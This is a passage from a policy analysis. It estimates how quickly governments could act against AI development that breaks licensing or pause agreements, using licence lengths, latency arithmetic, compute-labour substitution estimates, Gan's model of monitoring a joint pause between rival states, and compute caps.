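| Detection | About two days after release | 30 seconds for one verdict, perhaps a day for a dependable record |
| Confirmation | Less than a day before the order, then 19 days of tests and fixes | No measurement; 19 days if it resembles June |
| Decision | Within the same day | A day at best, probably longer between states |
| Delivery | One letter | Nothing to deliver if the authority refuses a renewal |
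| Effect | About four and a half hours after the letter | Minutes if officials cut the power, up to 30 days under a monthly licence |

Suppose inspectors judge a chip on a day's readings, take 19 days to confirm what they have found, and get a decision a day later. If the chip renewed a 30-day licence just before the decision, the worst case is:

1 + 19 + 1 + 30 = 51 days

A classifier that worked instantly would reduce this to 50 days. Replacing the monthly licence with a daily one would instead reduce it to 22 days, and people would account for 20 of those. More reliable classifiers would still help because their alarms would need less checking, but faster ones would save almost no time.

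At hidden sites, however, detection could take longer than all the other steps combined. The calculation also assumes that the chips already have the licensing mechanism, but mechanisms that need new chip designs are years away.

### Speed times delay

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the research is going:

progress before restraint = speed-up × delay

At ten times the usual pace, a 30-day licence allows 300 days of ordinary progress, or about ten months.

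Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much software progress would speed up at a company that has fully automated its research. In this scenario, 30 equally able AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. Forethought estimates that software would progress at 2 to 32 times its 2020 to 2024 pace, with a median of 8. Its evidence includes small surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model that gives 15. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

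| Speed-up | 1-day delay | 30-day delay | 51-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 days | 2 months | 3 months |
| 8 | 8 days | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10 | 10 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 32 | 32 days | 32 months | 54 months |

Forethought's speed-ups apply only to software. It attributes half of recent AI progress to growing compute, so with a fixed stock of chips, eight months of software progress would equal about four months of overall progress. It gives a roughly 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of overall progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

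The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, though research might accelerate as better AI systems take it over. At Forethought's median settings, this acceleration makes little difference over a month. Software efficiency would at first double about every 11 days, down from three months, and each doubling would take about 3 percent less time than the one before. A 30-day delay would allow 2.7 doublings, compared with 2.6 at a constant speed, so the same chips could do the work of more than six times as many. With the settings most favourable to acceleration and the same starting speed, there would be almost four doublings.

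Estimates from 2026 suggest that progress is not yet that fast. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, which would make a 30-day delay equivalent to less than two months of progress at the earlier pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents launched, the productivity gain per point has been about 9 percent, and it has been rising.

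The same paper describes a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up only some kinds of improvement until the others hold progress back. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can gain at most a factor of two. Such a spurt could end before a slow authority responds.

Forecasters expect the next stage to be much faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites AI Futures Project medians of 9 to 18 months for the step from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. These forecasts are very uncertain, with 90th percentiles ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years. In Gan's own 18-month scenario, the first month covers about 1.3 percent of the distance and the last month about 25 percent. A one-month delay would therefore correspond to about 19 times as much progress at the end as at the beginning.

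### How much a cut in compute slows research

A restraint may leave some compute running, as when an authority slows a cluster but does not stop it. The effect on research depends on whether people and AI agents can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Economists describe this with a formula for two inputs:

pace = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments and L is the labour of researchers, human or AI, both set to 1 at today's level. The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the two are complements, and adding labour to a fixed stock of chips can raise the pace to at most 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. That ceiling is 2 times at ρ = −1, about 6 times at −0.4 and 32 times at −0.2. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

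Sceptics of very fast software progress expect ρ to be well below zero. Epoch AI, for instance, cites an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that studies of other industries usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply the labour by thousands. He adds that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments.

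Sceptics can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress did not slow. His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute becomes a serious limit only late in the process. This is a reasonable argument against applying figures from factories to AI research, but it isn't based on a direct measurement of AI research.

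Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily labour can replace compute in AI research. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they examined how far companies shifted their spending towards compute as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when compute and labour can readily replace each other. They estimated it at 2.58 using total research compute, but at −0.10 when they instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

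The two results support opposite sides of the dispute, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The second looks especially fragile because, for lack of data, they assumed that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they helped to write, calls the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves the role of experimental compute to future research.

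Davidson, Whitfill and Wu asked what happens when labour grows and compute stays fixed. The same formula applies when a restraint removes compute. The table shows how a hundredfold cut in compute affects research that was running at ten times its normal pace.

| Assumption | Slowdown | Pace left, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Labour readily replaces compute (elasticity 2.58) | 1.02-fold | 9.8 times |
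| Researchers' guess that a tenfold cut slows them by 40 percent | 2.8-fold | 3.6 times |
| Pace varies with the square root of compute | Tenfold | Normal |
| ρ = −0.2 | About 53-fold | A fifth |
| Compute binds fully | Hundredfold | A tenth |

The first and fourth rows assume that AI agents have already multiplied research labour a thousandfold and keep working. The guess in the second row comes from interviews that Forethought cites. It was made for a tenfold cut, and applying it to a hundredfold cut is speculative. In the middle row, the restraint only cancels out the speed-up from automation.

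This range is so wide partly because the agents keep working, as they would under an inference-only rule. A lapsed licence stops agents as well as experiments. If both inputs fall a hundredfold, the formula gives a hundredfold drop in research effort whatever the value of ρ. The pace of research might fall less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and a smaller group duplicates less. With Forethought's adjustment for this, the slowdown would be about 16-fold. The dispute over bottlenecks therefore matters much more for rules that let the agents keep working than for rules that stop whole chips.

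### A pause in which the time to respond shrinks

Gan's paper models how much time two rival states would have to respond to a secret violation of a joint pause. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower, and both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumed improving its AI on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag, because 81 percent of its progress initially comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and these run out as the gap closes.

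Each side's chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year, slightly faster than the 3.3-fold annual growth that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports for the stock of chips. The pace of research varies with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that waited longer before cheating would have more chips and would catch up faster. It would need 8.61 months if it started a year into the pause and 5.74 months if it started after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

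The second part of the model asks whether both countries would still pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings per month that it would produce if the other side were cheating:

monitoring needed = 0.383 ÷ months available to respond

most that either country will pay for = 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 findings per month

The 0.383 reflects how tempting it is to cheat, 1.5 is each country's gain from cooperating, and 27 is the cost of monitoring. The two amounts are equal when 6.89 months are available, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, at least one country would prefer racing to paying for monitoring.

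| Monitoring cost | Delay in responding | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Half | None | Month 31.8 |
| Baseline | None | Month 18.9 |
| Baseline | 1 month | Month 14.8 |
| Baseline | 2 months | Month 10.9 |
| Double | None | It never starts |

The limit is 31.8 months because Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, and anyone who started cheating later would not catch up in time. Each month that a government takes to act on a finding shortens the agreement by about four months.

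Gan offers these dates as outputs of a scenario, not as forecasts. Gan chose the numbers for how much governments value survival and strategic control, because there is no evidence for them. The model also rests on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself, although the leader still reaches the final milestone first in Gan's example. Countries that are more alike have less time from the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost the agreement would never begin.

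The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates, because it follows from growing compute. In this model, the countries could keep the time to respond at 12 months by freezing their stocks of chips as well as their research.

In the model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start of the pause has only a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret advance in time. Detection would take about 31 months on average, making it the longest part of the response.

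### Shorter licences and automatic slowing

Moving from a monthly to a daily licence removes up to 29 days of delay, which at ten times the usual pace is about nine and a half months of progress. Hourly licences would add little, because they would cut the latency in the earlier example only from 22 days to about 21. Short licences don't depend on the quality of an alarm, but they leave honest operators little time to fix an outage before their chips stop. If an outage stopped one rival state's chips, that state might suspect an attack and refuse to renew the other's licences before anyone had found the fault.

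Automatic slowing is meant to limit the progress a cluster makes while people check an alarm. Suppose an alarm immediately cuts a cluster to a tenth of its compute, and inspectors take 19 days to confirm the alarm. Without the cut, a cluster working at ten times the usual pace would make 190 days of progress in that time. With the cut, it would make about 60 days of progress if pace varies with the square root of compute, or 19 days if pace is proportional to compute.

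A false alarm that cut 100,000 chips to a tenth of their speed for 19 days would cost between $62 million and $123 million at the rental prices used earlier. A single classifier verdict could not trigger the slowdown, because the classifier would wrongly flag compliant chips many times a day. A long run of suspicious readings together with a failed replay would be much stronger evidence. Automatic slowing also requires a monitor on the chip or a network throttle that the verifier controls, since a distant authority that receives an alarm can only block the next licence.

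If an alarm slows chips automatically, a rival able to forge its readings could hold back a competitor's research, and the victim might retaliate. It would be safer to limit the automatic slowdown to the suspected cluster and have it expire after a day or so unless officials from both sides extend it. One day at a tenth of full speed would cost the operator of 100,000 chips about $3 million to $6 million, which is tolerable if false alarms are rare.

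Slowing a suspect cluster for a day is easy to reverse, but restarting an AI race is not, so people should decide whether to do it. In Gan's game, a country that catches the other cheating restarts its own AI development, which ends the pause. Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is true and leaves false findings to future work. If false findings came at a rate of 1 percent a month and triggered the restart automatically, a 36-month pause would have about a 30 percent chance of ending by mistake.

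### Rules agreed in advance

Better preparation could speed up confirmation and decision without automating either. In June the US government had the power to act but no settled procedure for using it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the order as arbitrary because it rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

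The next review was somewhat faster. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and received clearance for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System…*. The administration reportedly completed a framework for such reviews in August but has not published it, so even the range of models it covers is unclear, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*. Secrecy probably also slows reviews, because companies can't prepare evidence for a test they don't know about.

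A published procedure could specify the tests, who runs them, how long they may take and what happens if time runs out. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. The deadlines would have to be short if research were moving fast. The R Street Institute points out that the June executive order on frontier models settled on a 30-day window. If research moved at ten times the usual pace, that window would allow ten months of progress.

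Agreed rules should make accidental escalation less likely, because each state would know what the other was about to do and why. But they could make false alarms worse if they forced officials to act whenever a reading crossed a threshold, even when the officials could see that the reading was faulty. Developers would also learn to stay just below the threshold. Rules that fix the timetable and the first, reversible step, but leave the final judgement to people, would largely avoid both problems.

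### Standing caps on research compute

A standing cap applies before anyone breaks a rule, so it doesn't have to wait for an alarm. It also gives governments longer to deal with violations by keeping research slower. Turning the earlier formula round gives:

longest acceptable delay = acceptable progress ÷ speed-up

Suppose a government can accept 90 days of ordinary progress before a restraint takes effect, and research on all available chips would run at ten times the usual pace. The table shows how long the government would have under different caps.

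| Share of research compute allowed | Researchers' guess | Square root of compute | Compute binds fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 days | 9 days | 9 days |
| A tenth | 15 days | 28 days | 90 days |
| A hundredth | 25 days | 90 days | 900 days |

With no cap, nine days is much too short for a June-style review, which would take 22 days with daily licences. Capping compute at a tenth would allow enough time if pace varies with the square root of compute, but not if the researchers' guess is right. If that guess is right, even a cap of a hundredth would not allow the 51 days needed with monthly licences.

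The cap would have to cover the agents' inference as well as the experiments. A violation would show up as a steady excess on the meters, which inspectors could recheck before accusing anyone, so caps are less likely than a sudden shutdown to cause accidental escalation. Their main drawback is that they restrict honest developers every day, including those doing safety research, unless the rule exempts them.

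Like any fixed limit on computation, the cap would need regular tightening. If it cut compute to a tenth, and the pace of research varied with the square root of compute, developers would still make about 3.2 years of ordinary software progress each year.
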